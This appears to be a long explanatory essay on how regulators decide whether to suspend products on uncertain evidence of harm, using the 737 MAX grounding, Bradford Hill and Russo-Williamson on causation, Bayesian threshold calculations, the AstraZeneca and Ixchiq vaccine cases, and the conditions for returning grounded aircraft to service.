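There was already some evidence that pilots might not handle an unwanted MCAS activation in time. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely. By November, investigators therefore knew of two crews who had faced a false reading, and one of those crews had survived.

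### One crew in a hundred

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated the remaining danger with the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which predicts how many accidents an uncorrected fault will cause. They assumed the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft. They projected that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, more than 15 fatal crashes would kill more than 2,900 people over 30 years, even with the directive in force.

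The projection depended on a guess about pilots. The engineers assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In simplified form, the calculation is:

expected crashes = false readings that trigger MCAS × share of crews who fail to cope

If one crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false readings over the life of the fleet. The number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, and the table shows the effect of changing only that share. The last column roughly estimates the risk before July 2019, when the FAA expected the new software to be ready. It assumes an average of 400 aircraft flying and the same risk per aircraft every year.

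| Share of crews who fail | Fatal crashes over 30 years | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 70% |

The last column helps explain why the FAA did not ground the aircraft. The figure of fifteen crashes assumes that MCAS would stay unfixed for 30 years, which nobody intended. A 2% chance of a crash in the next seven months is high for an airliner, but officials could have persuaded themselves that it was tolerable while Boeing finished the software. At a failure rate of one crew in ten, the risk would have been very hard to defend.

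The estimate of false readings seems to have been reasonable. It works out to about one for every 96 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year). If Boeing delivered the MAX at a steady pace, the fleet had accumulated about 170 aircraft-years by the Lion Air crash, so one or two false readings were to be expected. The estimate for crews looks much worse. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance that at least one of the two crews who had faced the fault would fail is about 2%. Two flights are far too few to establish the true rate, and neither crew had seen the directive, but those flights were a good reason to doubt the assumption.

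Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's. That agreement is reassuring only if Boeing had a better basis than the FAA for estimating how pilots would react. The FAA's review board considered the directive and Boeing's guidance sufficient until the software was ready. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

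The FAA could make this calculation only because it knew the mechanism, which let it identify a remedy, assign the remedy a 99% success rate and conclude that the MAX could keep flying. Without a known mechanism, it would have had an unexplained crash of a nearly new aircraft type and no obvious instruction to give pilots. The FAA understood most of the chain of events well, which may have made the part it understood poorly, the pilots' reactions, look more certain than it was.

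### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. The crash showed that even pilots who remembered the directive's procedure could run out of time. Ethiopian investigators later found that the crew had used the cutout switches, as instructed, but could not turn the wheel by hand. By then the aircraft was flying very fast, which made the wheel much harder to move. The crew apparently reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

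None of this was known on the first day. On 11 March the FAA told other countries' authorities that outside reports were drawing similarities with the Lion Air crash but that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. Individual FAA engineers recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two crashes looked similar to them, according to a 2023 review by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General. Officials at headquarters and in the Seattle certification office decided to wait for more detailed data, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

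One engineer also drafted a new risk estimate on 12 March. According to Shepardson, it put the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25%, and the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. If the estimate applied to the 387 aircraft then in service worldwide, it implies about one crash every 220 aircraft-years, whereas the December analysis implied one every 9,600. Dividing the fleet's flying time by its two crashes gives about one every 140, so the draft estimate was much closer to the observed rate than to the December one.

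The draft had little influence. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*, quotes the Inspector General as saying that the engineer never completed it and managers did not review it, because detailed flight data was lacking. In 2019, however, the FAA told FlightGlobal that a risk analysis completed on 12 March had supported the grounding. If both accounts refer to the same document, the FAA's description was misleading.

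At 6:10 that evening, Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, announced that the agency's review of the available data showed "no systemic performance issues" and provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". But data on routine operations were a poor test of MCAS. US airlines had only 74 of the aircraft. Even if each had flown for a full year, the FAA would have expected fewer than one false reading among them, based on the December figures. So a clean record in the United States was quite likely whether or not the MAX was dangerous.

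Officials had a better reason to hesitate. In AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, Mark Phelps quotes the Inspector General's finding that the FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March but struggled to compare them with the more detailed Lion Air data. Officials also heard that the aircraft's configuration suggested MCAS was not involved. "Configuration" probably meant the flap position, since MCAS could not have activated if the flaps were still extended.

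Doubt about whether MCAS had caused the second crash should have reassured the FAA less than it did. If MCAS was not the cause, a bomb or a bird strike might have been, and neither would have been evidence about the design. But the cause might also have been a second, undiscovered fault in the MAX, and the directive to pilots would not have protected against that. By asking whether MCAS was responsible, officials risked treating evidence against one mechanism as evidence that the aircraft was safe.

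### The authorities that did not wait

China's aviation authority grounded the MAX on 11 March, noting that both crashes had involved newly delivered aircraft and had happened soon after take-off. The next day Britain's regulator closed its airspace to the MAX as a precaution, although it acknowledged that it did not have enough information from the flight recorders. EASA suspended flights the same day because it could not rule out that similar causes had contributed to both crashes. Australia, Malaysia and Singapore had also acted by then, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

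The three authorities whose reasons are described here acted on a statistical signal, and none claimed to know why the second aircraft had crashed. The signal consisted of only two crashes, but it was stronger than that number suggests. If a comparable airliner has one fatal crash in five million flights, and the MAX had made about half a million flights (roughly five a day for each aircraft), chance alone would produce two or more crashes about once in 200 times. The resemblance between the crashes made coincidence even less likely, because most fatal accidents do not begin with a new aircraft struggling to climb in the first few minutes of flight.

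These authorities had no better data than the FAA, and may have had less. The main difference was that the FAA wanted evidence of a connection between the two crashes before acting, whereas EASA acted because it could not exclude one. A false alarm would have stranded passengers and cost airlines money, perhaps only for a few days if investigators had quickly found an unrelated cause in the recorder data. Elwell later argued that grounding an aircraft without data also makes it harder to know when to let it fly again.

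The FAA's heavily criticized three-day delay was probably much less dangerous than the four months before it. By the engineer's draft estimate, the 74 US aircraft had about a 0.3% chance of a crash between 10 and 13 March. At the same rate, the worldwide fleet had nearly a 40% chance of a crash between the November directive and the day flight 302 took off. That figure relies on hindsight, since the engineer already knew about the second crash, but even a tenth of it would be at least twice what the FAA's December assumption implies for the same period.

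### The order of 13 March

Bahrami told the House committee that Boeing asked for an urgent call on the morning of 13 March and showed the flight paths of the two aircraft overlaid on a screen, where they looked alike. Investigators at the crash site had also found a flap actuator, the device that moves a flap, in the retracted position, so MCAS could have been active. Because of this evidence, Bahrami walked to Elwell's office and said that they needed to ground the fleet.

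The FAA announced the grounding at three o'clock that afternoon. The FAA's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) attributes the decision to new evidence from the site and "newly refined satellite data". The legal order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is worded more cautiously. It says the aircraft's configuration after take-off and its flight path indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, which called for further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause" that "needs to be better understood and addressed".

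The order does not mention MCAS, the angle-of-attack sensor or the November directive. It also does not contain a failure rate or a probability of another crash. The FAA's emergency powers did not require the order to include any of these.

Knowing the mechanism nevertheless helped officials interpret the evidence. The retracted flap mattered to Bahrami because he knew that MCAS works only with the flaps up. The similar flight paths were only suggestive on their own, but together with the flap they connected the second crash to a fault that the FAA had already described to pilots. Officials had not grounded the aircraft for that fault after the first crash because they thought they had a temporary remedy, which the second crash showed to be unreliable.

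The FAA could have learned this without waiting for another accident. It could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, without telling them what to expect, and given them a false reading and all the warnings it triggers. If even three of 20 crews had crashed, the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail would have been almost impossible to defend, because at that rate three or more crashes among 20 crews would happen only about once in 1,000 tries. The test would have measured the least certain number in the calculation at no risk to passengers, and nobody would have needed to explain why the crews failed.

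### What the Inspector General found

The Inspector General concluded in 2023 that the FAA had broadly followed its usual process after both crashes, but that the process needed improvement. According to HSToday, a security news site, the main findings were that the FAA had not updated its order and guidance for these risk assessments in more than a decade, that its engineers did not all receive the same training, and that it lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations. The lack of data on pilot reactions mattered most in December 2018.

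The FAA accepted all seven of the Inspector General's recommendations, including one to document how it makes urgent safety decisions such as grounding a fleet. The FAA had detailed methods for estimating a danger but no clear rule for turning the estimate into a decision. GAO had found the same problem with the FDA and medicines. The FAA's process also left a lot of room for engineers' judgement, which can be valuable when data are scarce. But on 11 and 12 March, the engineers who judged that the aircraft should stop flying had no formal way to overrule managers who wanted to wait.

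In 2023, a device meant to protect the MAX's engines after a bird strike twice filled an aircraft with smoke. Investigators later criticised the FAA for relying too heavily on human judgement when it assessed that risk, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

Congress also ordered an independent review of TARAM. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the reviewers (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*), so they could judge only the general method. *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (National Academies, 2022) suggests that the board should consider the uncertainty in an estimate when deciding whether a condition is unsafe and how urgently to act. In December 2018 that could have meant giving the board a range for the share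 of crews who would fail. A range of one in 100 to one in ten would have put the chance of a crash before the fix at 2% to 22%, and the board would have had to decide whether it could accept the higher figure.

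## Weighing both kinds of evidence and setting a threshold

A regulator has to judge how likely it is that a product caused harm, and how high that likelihood must be to justify suspending it. An expert panel attributed bowel obstruction to the RotaShield vaccine without knowing the mechanism, while the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even though it knew how MCAS could crash one. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can establish a cause without knowing the mechanism, but a regulator can often decide what to do without settling that dispute.

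### Hill on plausibility

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, thought that a mechanism was useful but that nobody should insist on one. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. They include the strength of the association, whether different researchers find it in different places, whether more exposure brings more harm, whether removing the suspected cause stops the harm, and plausibility, meaning how well the claim fits known biology.

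Hill did not consider any of the nine indispensable, and he was convinced that "we cannot demand" plausibility, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. In the nineteenth century, a prize-winning essayist ridiculed the idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship could catch typhus from the vermin on sick people, although body lice do spread the disease.

Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national death rates, one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from nasal sinus cancer would have been expected. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and the extra cancers occurred only among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery had made changes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who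 started work after that year had developed nasal cancer.

Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill thought anyone would readily call this proof of a grave hazard. The 1923 changes served as an accidental experiment, because if smoking or the local air had caused the cancers, men hired in 1924 should have developed them too.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter standard in 2007. As Williamson (2019) restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, a researcher who wants to establish a cause in medicine normally has to establish both that the suspected cause and the effect are correlated, even after allowing for confounding, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

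The argument for requiring a mechanism is that correlations can arise without causation. The sample may be too small, or doctors may look harder for an illness in patients who took the drug. Two things may also rise over the same years for unrelated reasons. Williamson gives the example of mobile phones. Two large studies found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak. The agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

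In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, the philosopher Alex Broadbent (2011) objects that people can have excellent evidence of a cause long before they understand it. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis argued that medical students in a Vienna maternity ward were carrying childbed fever to mothers on their hands. After he made the students disinfect their hands, the ward's death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his explanation because they could not see how it would work, and women continued to die. Broadbent argues that if nobody had discovered germs, we would still have to dismiss Semmelweis today under the thesis, however many hospitals had repeated the result.

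Broadbent also thinks that demanding a mechanism favours what scientists already believe. Scientists who cannot imagine a mechanism are quick to doubt that one exists, so they may never look for it. Broadbent calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method".

Williamson replies to such critics that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. That evidence can come from animal experiments, autopsies or clinical studies. This answers the objection but makes the thesis much less demanding, because any set of studies good enough to rule out chance and confounding also gives good reason to think that some mechanism exists. On this reading, Semmelweis and the panel that blamed RotaShield probably both met the standard.

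The remaining disagreement is about the value of laboratory evidence. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks studies by their reliability, tends to put reasoning from mechanisms at or near the bottom. Williamson wants regulators and doctors to consider such reasoning alongside clinical studies. One worry is that this would let researchers' prejudices back in, which is reasonable because an expert can think of a way for almost any product to do harm. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) try to answer this charge in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* Broadbent points out that showing how a product could cause a harm is different from showing that it did. The software theory of Toyota's accelerating cars had the same problem.

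### Reasons to act without proof

Hill and Williamson agree that people can have good reason to act before anyone has established a cause. For Williamson, establishing a cause requires great confidence that later evidence will not overturn the conclusion. Taking a precaution may require much less confidence if it has little downside, or if doing nothing could cause serious harm.

Hill wanted scientists to judge evidence without regard to the consequences, but he expected some decisions to require stronger evidence than others. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because a mistake would do little harm to the patient or the manufacturer. Replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer would take "fair" evidence. Making people give up cigarettes, or a fuel they like to burn at home, would take very strong evidence. *Causality and the Interpretation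 of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives a similar example, in which an authority might ban an unimportant food additive on weak evidence.

CDC took this approach with RotaShield when it recommended postponing vaccination based on data that it said did not establish a cause. But "slight" and "fair" are vague, so two officials who agree about the evidence could still disagree about whether it is enough.

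### The threshold probability

A simple calculation makes the standard explicit. Suppose a medicine prevents some cases of serious illness and may be causing others. Let p be the probability that it is causing them, H the number it causes each month if so, and C the number it prevents each month. Leaving the medicine in use costs p × H illnesses a month on average, and suspending it costs C. The authority should therefore suspend it when

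p × H > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ H

Suspending a product does more good than leaving it in use if the probability that it is harmful is above C ÷ H, where C is the benefit lost by suspending it and H is the harm it would cause if it is harmful. If a medicine prevents 10 illnesses a month and would cause 40 a month if it is harmful, the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

The authority can estimate p with Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior, the probability before the new evidence, and updates it:

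new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the medicine is harmful than if it is harmless. Suppose one in 100 similar medicines causes this illness, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A statistical signal with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. If scientists already knew of a plausible mechanism, and one in five medicines with such a mechanism causes the illness, the prior odds would be 1 to 4, and the same signal would raise them to 20 to 4, a probability of 83%.

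| Evidence | Probability of harm (p) | If H = 40 (threshold 25%) | If H = 100 (threshold 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 17% | 7 illnesses expected a month: leave in use | 17 expected: suspend |
| Signal and plausible mechanism | 83% | 33 expected: suspend | 83 expected: suspend |

When the medicine, if harmful, would cause 40 illnesses a month, the decision to suspend it depends on whether there is a known mechanism. At 100 illnesses a month, the signal alone justifies suspension, even though the medicine is probably harmless. A rule that always required a mechanism would keep that medicine on sale and lead to an average of seven extra illnesses a month.

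The likelihood ratio is easy to confuse with statistical significance. The heater that had ten fires instead of the expected five would pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. But a count of exactly ten is only about seven times as probable if the heater doubles the risk as if it is harmless. If the prior probability of a doubled risk were 1%, the signal would raise it to only 6.5%.

People can also easily give a mechanism too much weight. In the table, knowing the mechanism multiplies the odds by about 25. That figure may be fair if scientists proposed the mechanism before the signal appeared, or have tested it since. But suppose experts who see a signal can think of a mechanism for every harmful medicine and for half of the harmless ones. Finding a mechanism then only doubles the odds, and the final probability is 29% instead of 83%.

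### Waiting for better evidence

A regulator can also collect more evidence before making a lasting decision. Take the medicine with a 17% probability of harm, H = 40 and C = 10, and suppose that a one-month study could settle whether it is harmful. Counting both the illnesses it causes and those it would have prevented, the options have these average costs over a year:

| Option | Illnesses over a year |
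|---|---|
| Suspend for the whole year | 120 |
| Leave in use all year, with no study | 81 |
| Suspend during the study, then follow the result | 28 |
| Leave in use during the study, then follow the result | 25 |

Ordering the study prevents more than 50 illnesses here. Officials and the public tend to argue about whether to suspend the medicine during that first month, which makes a difference of only about three illnesses. The balance changes if the study takes a year or if H is much larger. A study does not help the decision if the authority would do the same thing whatever the result.

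Suspending a product can make the evidence harder to collect, because nobody new is using it. CDC avoided much of this with RotaShield because it could study infants who had already received the vaccine. It also acted outside the rotavirus season, when C was close to zero.

### Limits of the calculation

The calculation requires numbers that an authority may not have, and one bad guess can decide the result, as the FAA's assumption about pilots did for the 737 MAX. Trying a range of values shows whether the decision would change. The size of the harm is often as uncertain as its existence, and the authority then has to average over the possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that a medicine causes 100 illnesses a month and a 40% chance that it causes five, the average is 12 a month. That would justify suspending the medicine if it prevents ten a month, even though it probably causes five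 or none.

The harm from a suspension can continue long after an authority lifts it. Japanese girls did not start receiving the HPV vaccine again as soon as researchers had cleared it. An authority that counted only the vaccinations missed during the pause would have set C much too low.

Adding up illnesses also ignores who suffers them. A vaccine may injure a healthy person who would never have caught the disease, while the people it saves never learn that it saved them. Some officials would give more weight to an injury from a product they approved than to an illness they failed to prevent. They could count each injury as two illnesses, for example, which halves the threshold, but the calculation doesn't show whether they should.

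Finally, the authority usually has options between suspending a product for everyone and leaving it alone. It can apply the calculation separately to each group of users and restrict the product to the groups it still benefits. European regulators did this with a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021.

### Blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine

AstraZeneca's vaccine used a modified chimpanzee adenovirus, a type of common cold virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells. On 11 March 2021 Denmark paused its use after a vaccinated woman died with an unusual combination of blood clots, bleeding and a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded that clots in general were no more common among vaccinated people than in the rest of the population.

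This was true but did not address Denmark's concern about a rare type of clotting. By 15 March, Germany's vaccine regulator knew of seven people with clots in the veins that drain the brain, among 1.6 million who had received the vaccine. It would have expected about one case within two weeks of vaccination. By the formula for weekly monitoring, seven cases are about 2,000 times as probable if the vaccine multiplies the risk by seven as if it adds no risk. Even an official who had initially seen only a one in 1,000 chance that the vaccine was responsible should then have raised it to about 67%. That figure is somewhat too high, because the formula uses whichever increase in risk fits best and investigators chose this illness after seeing the reports. Germany, France and Italy paused the vaccine on 15 March.

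Researchers described a mechanism within a week. On 19 March, a team led by Andreas Greinacher at the University of Greifswald announced that patients had antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies and the protein form clusters that activate more platelets. The activated platelets stick together in clots and are soon used up, so a patient can have dangerous clots and too few platelets at the same time. A Norwegian team found the same antibodies in five health workers. The mechanism was plausible from the start because the blood thinner heparin occasionally causes a very similar disorder.

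By then most countries were already resuming vaccination. EMA had concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, although it could not rule out a link with the rare clots. Stronger evidence of a link would not have changed this conclusion for most people, because Covid-19 was so much more dangerous. On 7 April, statisticians at the University of Cambridge published estimates for each age group of the serious clotting the vaccine would cause and the intensive-care admissions it would prevent over 16 weeks. Where infections were fairly rare, the figures per 100,000 people were:

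| Age | Admissions prevented (C) | Serious harms caused (H) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 73% |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 | Over 100% |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 | Over 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that the authority should keep using the vaccine even if it is certain to cause the harm. By April, the evidence of causation was strong enough to justify offering people in their twenties an alternative, at least while infections were rare. If infections were common, the vaccine would prevent 6.9 admissions in that age group, and the group's threshold would also exceed 100%.

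The estimate of H was too low. It relied on 79 British cases, about four per million doses, whereas the eventual figure was about 16 per million first doses. But even a fourfold increase in the risk to people in their sixties would have left their threshold far above 100%.

Countries made different decisions from much the same evidence. Germany limited the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over. Britain offered alternatives to people under 30, and later to those under 40. Denmark stopped using the vaccine in April, which was easier to justify because it had few infections and enough doses of other vaccines. The pauses also damaged public confidence, a harm that the Cambridge table leaves out. In YouGov's polls, the share of Germans who considered the vaccine unsafe rose from about 40% in February to 55% after the pause.

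The age limits were based on case counts, because the antibodies did not predict who would fall ill. Knowing the mechanism was more useful in hospitals, where doctors could test for the antibodies, avoid heparin and give a treatment that blocks the platelet reaction. It also made officials quicker to suspect Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used a human adenovirus. On 13 April, US agencies recommended pausing that vaccine after only six cases of the same kind among nearly seven million doses.

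Scientists took much longer to find out where the antibodies came from. In 2023 doctors described the same disorder in people who had caught an ordinary adenovirus but had not received the vaccine. In 2026 a team that included Greinacher traced the antibodies to an immune response against a protein inside the adenovirus. In people with certain inherited antibody genes, a chance mutation in an immune cell can redirect that response at platelet factor 4. The disorder requires both the genes and the mutation, which helps explain why it is so rare. AstraZeneca had already withdrawn the vaccine from the European market in 2024, citing a lack of demand.

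### Ixchiq and proof from a single patient

Doctors can sometimes show that a product harmed a particular patient without counting other cases. The US suspension of Ixchiq, the live chikungunya vaccine, relied partly on such evidence. An 84-year-old man developed encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, two days after vaccination and died. Chikungunya was spreading on the French island of La Réunion, where several of the reported patients had been vaccinated, so natural infection was an obvious alternative explanation for such illnesses. But a genetic test found the vaccine strain of the virus in the man's spinal fluid, and FDA (2025) called his death "directly attributable to the vaccine".

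In *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*, Prasad, the director of the FDA's vaccine centre, considered causation nearly certain in all five cases with a positive test for the vaccine strain. That is too strong for at least two of them, in which doctors found the strain only in the blood. The weakened virus normally circulates in the blood for some days after vaccination, even in people who stay well. The test rules out a natural infection as the source of the virus, but it does not show that the virus made the patient ill. The vaccine is still a likely cause, because the symptoms resembled chikungunya and began within four days of vaccination.

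So p was close to 100%, at least for older people, and the decision depended on how often the vaccine did harm and how much good it did. By mid-August 2025 the FDA had reports of 32 people with serious illnesses, of whom 21 had gone to hospital and three had died. The manufacturer, Valneva, estimated that 18,445 people aged 65 or over and 32,949 younger people had received the vaccine. That is one serious report for every 738 older people and one for every 4,707 younger people.

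Reportedly, none of the seven younger patients had the genetic test. Six of them had an illness like chikungunya, which was Prasad's main reason for inferring that the vaccine was also dangerous at their age. The known mechanism supports this inference, since the same live virus can multiply in younger people, but it does not show how often the virus makes them seriously ill.

The FDA's timing is harder to explain by the evidence. In May, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing the vaccine for people aged 60 and over. On 6 August, the FDA lifted the pause, added warnings and limited the vaccine to people at high risk of exposure. On 22 August, it suspended the licence. The FDA told Valneva that it based the decision on four newly found reports and what it already knew (FDA, 2025). The most important report described a 55-year-old man who was recovering from possible meningitis or a similar brain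 illness.

Four reports added to 28 could hardly have changed p or H much, and the FDA had finished its main comparison of benefits and risks in July, before it lifted the pause. The most likely explanation is that officials changed their view of how much risk was acceptable. George Tidmarsh was acting director of the vaccine centre when staff briefed him on the new label on 4 August, and Prasad was director when the centre suspended the licence. *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the FDA's use of its power to suspend a licence as rare and notes that the agency had previously left products on sale while it proposed to withdraw them.

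The FDA's comparison assumed that travellers were visiting an outbreak as bad as the one on La Réunion and that the vaccine was 97% effective, which no trial had shown. The table lists the comparison's figures, per 100,000 vaccinated people, alongside the rates of serious illness reported to the FDA.

| Travellers | Hospital stays prevented | Serious illnesses, FDA's comparison | Serious illnesses, from reports |
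|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12–64, up to four weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Aged 65 or over, up to four weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| Aged 12–64, six months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| Aged 65 or over, six months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

The figure of 485 is odd because it is 23 times the reported rate for people under 65 and makes the vaccine look more dangerous for the young than for the old, although the reports suggest the opposite. On a short trip, the vaccine does more harm than good with either set of figures. Over a six-month stay, it does more good than harm in both age groups if the reported rates are used. But reporting systems miss cases, and if doctors reported only half of them, the harm would slightly exceed the benefit in both groups. The FDA therefore had a good argument against giving Ixchiq to ordinary travellers and a much weaker one against giving it to people spending months in a severe outbreak.

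European regulators had acted on that difference a month earlier. According to EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025), the agency lifted its own restriction on vaccinating people aged 65 and over, but advised using the vaccine at any age only when the risk of chikungunya was significant. A doctor who follows this advice gives the vaccine only when C is large.

The US suspension became permanent without any ruling on whether the FDA had been right. In January 2026 the agency also put Valneva's permission to test the vaccine on hold, because a younger adult abroad had fallen seriously ill after receiving Ixchiq and two other vaccines together. Valneva (2026) said that Ixchiq was a plausible cause but that nobody had determined whether it was responsible. The company then gave up its US licence.

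In February 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), limited the vaccine to adults under 60 and excluded anyone with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease. In October it withdrew the authorisation. Valneva (2026) disagreed, saying the decision relied on safety data that were already known, but did not appeal because it was selling few doses in Britain.

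An authority can reasonably withdraw a vaccine without new evidence of harm if people can get a safer one. *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers*, advice from Britain's vaccination committee (JCVI), notes that a second vaccine, Vimkunya, contains no live virus and has not shown the same safety signal. With Vimkunya available, British travellers lose little if Ixchiq is withdrawn, so C is small and the threshold is low. The United States also had two chikungunya vaccines, which would have been a better argument for the suspension than the figure of 485.

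The European Union, Canada and Brazil still authorise Ixchiq. Brazil, where chikungunya spreads widely, has vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 in a pilot programme, and Valneva reports that no new safety problem has appeared. That report is of little use unless the company also publishes how many people fell seriously ill. At the rate reported to the FDA for people under 65, a group that size would have about 13 serious cases of a kind doctors already know about.

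## Deciding when a suspended product may return

Two weeks after the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, senators asked Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, why other countries had acted first. Elwell replied that if an authority grounds a fleet for "a definable reason, then you have something by which to unground them". In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), he adds that the countries that acted earlier had no data to offer the FAA. Several of them later asked the FAA what they might require before letting the MAX fly again. If Elwell was right, an authority that suspends a product on a statistical signal alone may have no basis for lifting the suspension, because nobody can fix an unidentified fault.

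The FAA's order was a poor example of this principle. Elwell told the same hearing that "we actually don't know the cause of the crash" and that the FAA had acted on a possible link between two similar flight paths. He promised that the MAX would return when the FAA's analysis of the facts showed that this was appropriate, which gave Boeing no specific target. EASA had suspended flights because it could not rule out a shared cause, which implied much the same condition for return, that investigators establish whether the crashes had a shared cause and that any such cause be fixed. According to FAA (2020), the authorities all eventually reviewed the same data from Boeing, whatever their reasons for grounding the aircraft.

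### Fixing a known cause

When investigators know the failure mechanism, the manufacturer has to remove the cause and show that the failure no longer happens. The FAA gave Boeing seven problems to solve before the 737 MAX could return. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes so far that the pilots cannot pull the nose back up. Boeing also made the alert for disagreeing sensors work on every MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor used on the Lion Air aircraft, so the sensor's manufacturer added an independent check to its repair instructions.

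The FAA also required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. In December 2018, FAA engineers had mistakenly assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react in time. The new requirement removed the need for such an estimate.

Boeing and the FAA discovered one of the seven problems only during the review. It was a very rare computer fault, separate from the sensor failure, that could also move the stabiliser and leave the pilots little time to respond. Boeing added a monitor that detects such commands and shuts them down. If the FAA had promised in March 2019 to lift the grounding as soon as MCAS was fixed, it might have had to break that promise or leave this fault in place.

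More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. A separate board, whose members had not worked on the MAX's original certification, checked Boeing's changes. The FAA rescinded the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Levin (2020), in *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, called it the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft and train their pilots, and FAA staff planned to inspect every newly built MAX in person, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The FAA allowed this return before Ethiopian investigators had finished their work on the second crash.

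### Containing the harm from an unknown cause

Six years before Elwell's testimony, the FAA had grounded another Boeing aircraft without knowing the cause and returned it to service in about three months. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery of the same model overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA grounded the US fleet that day and set a condition for its return, although a vague one. Airlines had to demonstrate that the batteries were safe, and the FAA promised to work with Boeing on a plan for return (FAA, 2013).

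The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) traces the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells, which set off thermal runaway that spread to the others. Investigators could not determine what caused the short circuit because the heat had destroyed too much of the evidence. Boeing identified 80 possible causes, but according to Professional Engineering's *Root cause of Boeing battery problems to remain unknown*, vice president Larry Loftis said the company might never know which was responsible.

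In the April directive that let the Boeing 787 fly again, FAA (2013) acknowledged that investigators had not determined the cause of either battery failure. Boeing had instead designed protection against all the possible causes. To make a cell less likely to fail, it insulated each cell electrically, narrowed its operating voltage range, improved drainage and tightened factory checks. It also added insulation between the cells to help stop one hot cell from igniting the next. If the battery burned anyway, a sealed steel enclosure would contain the fire and a titanium duct would carry the heat and smoke out of the aircraft.

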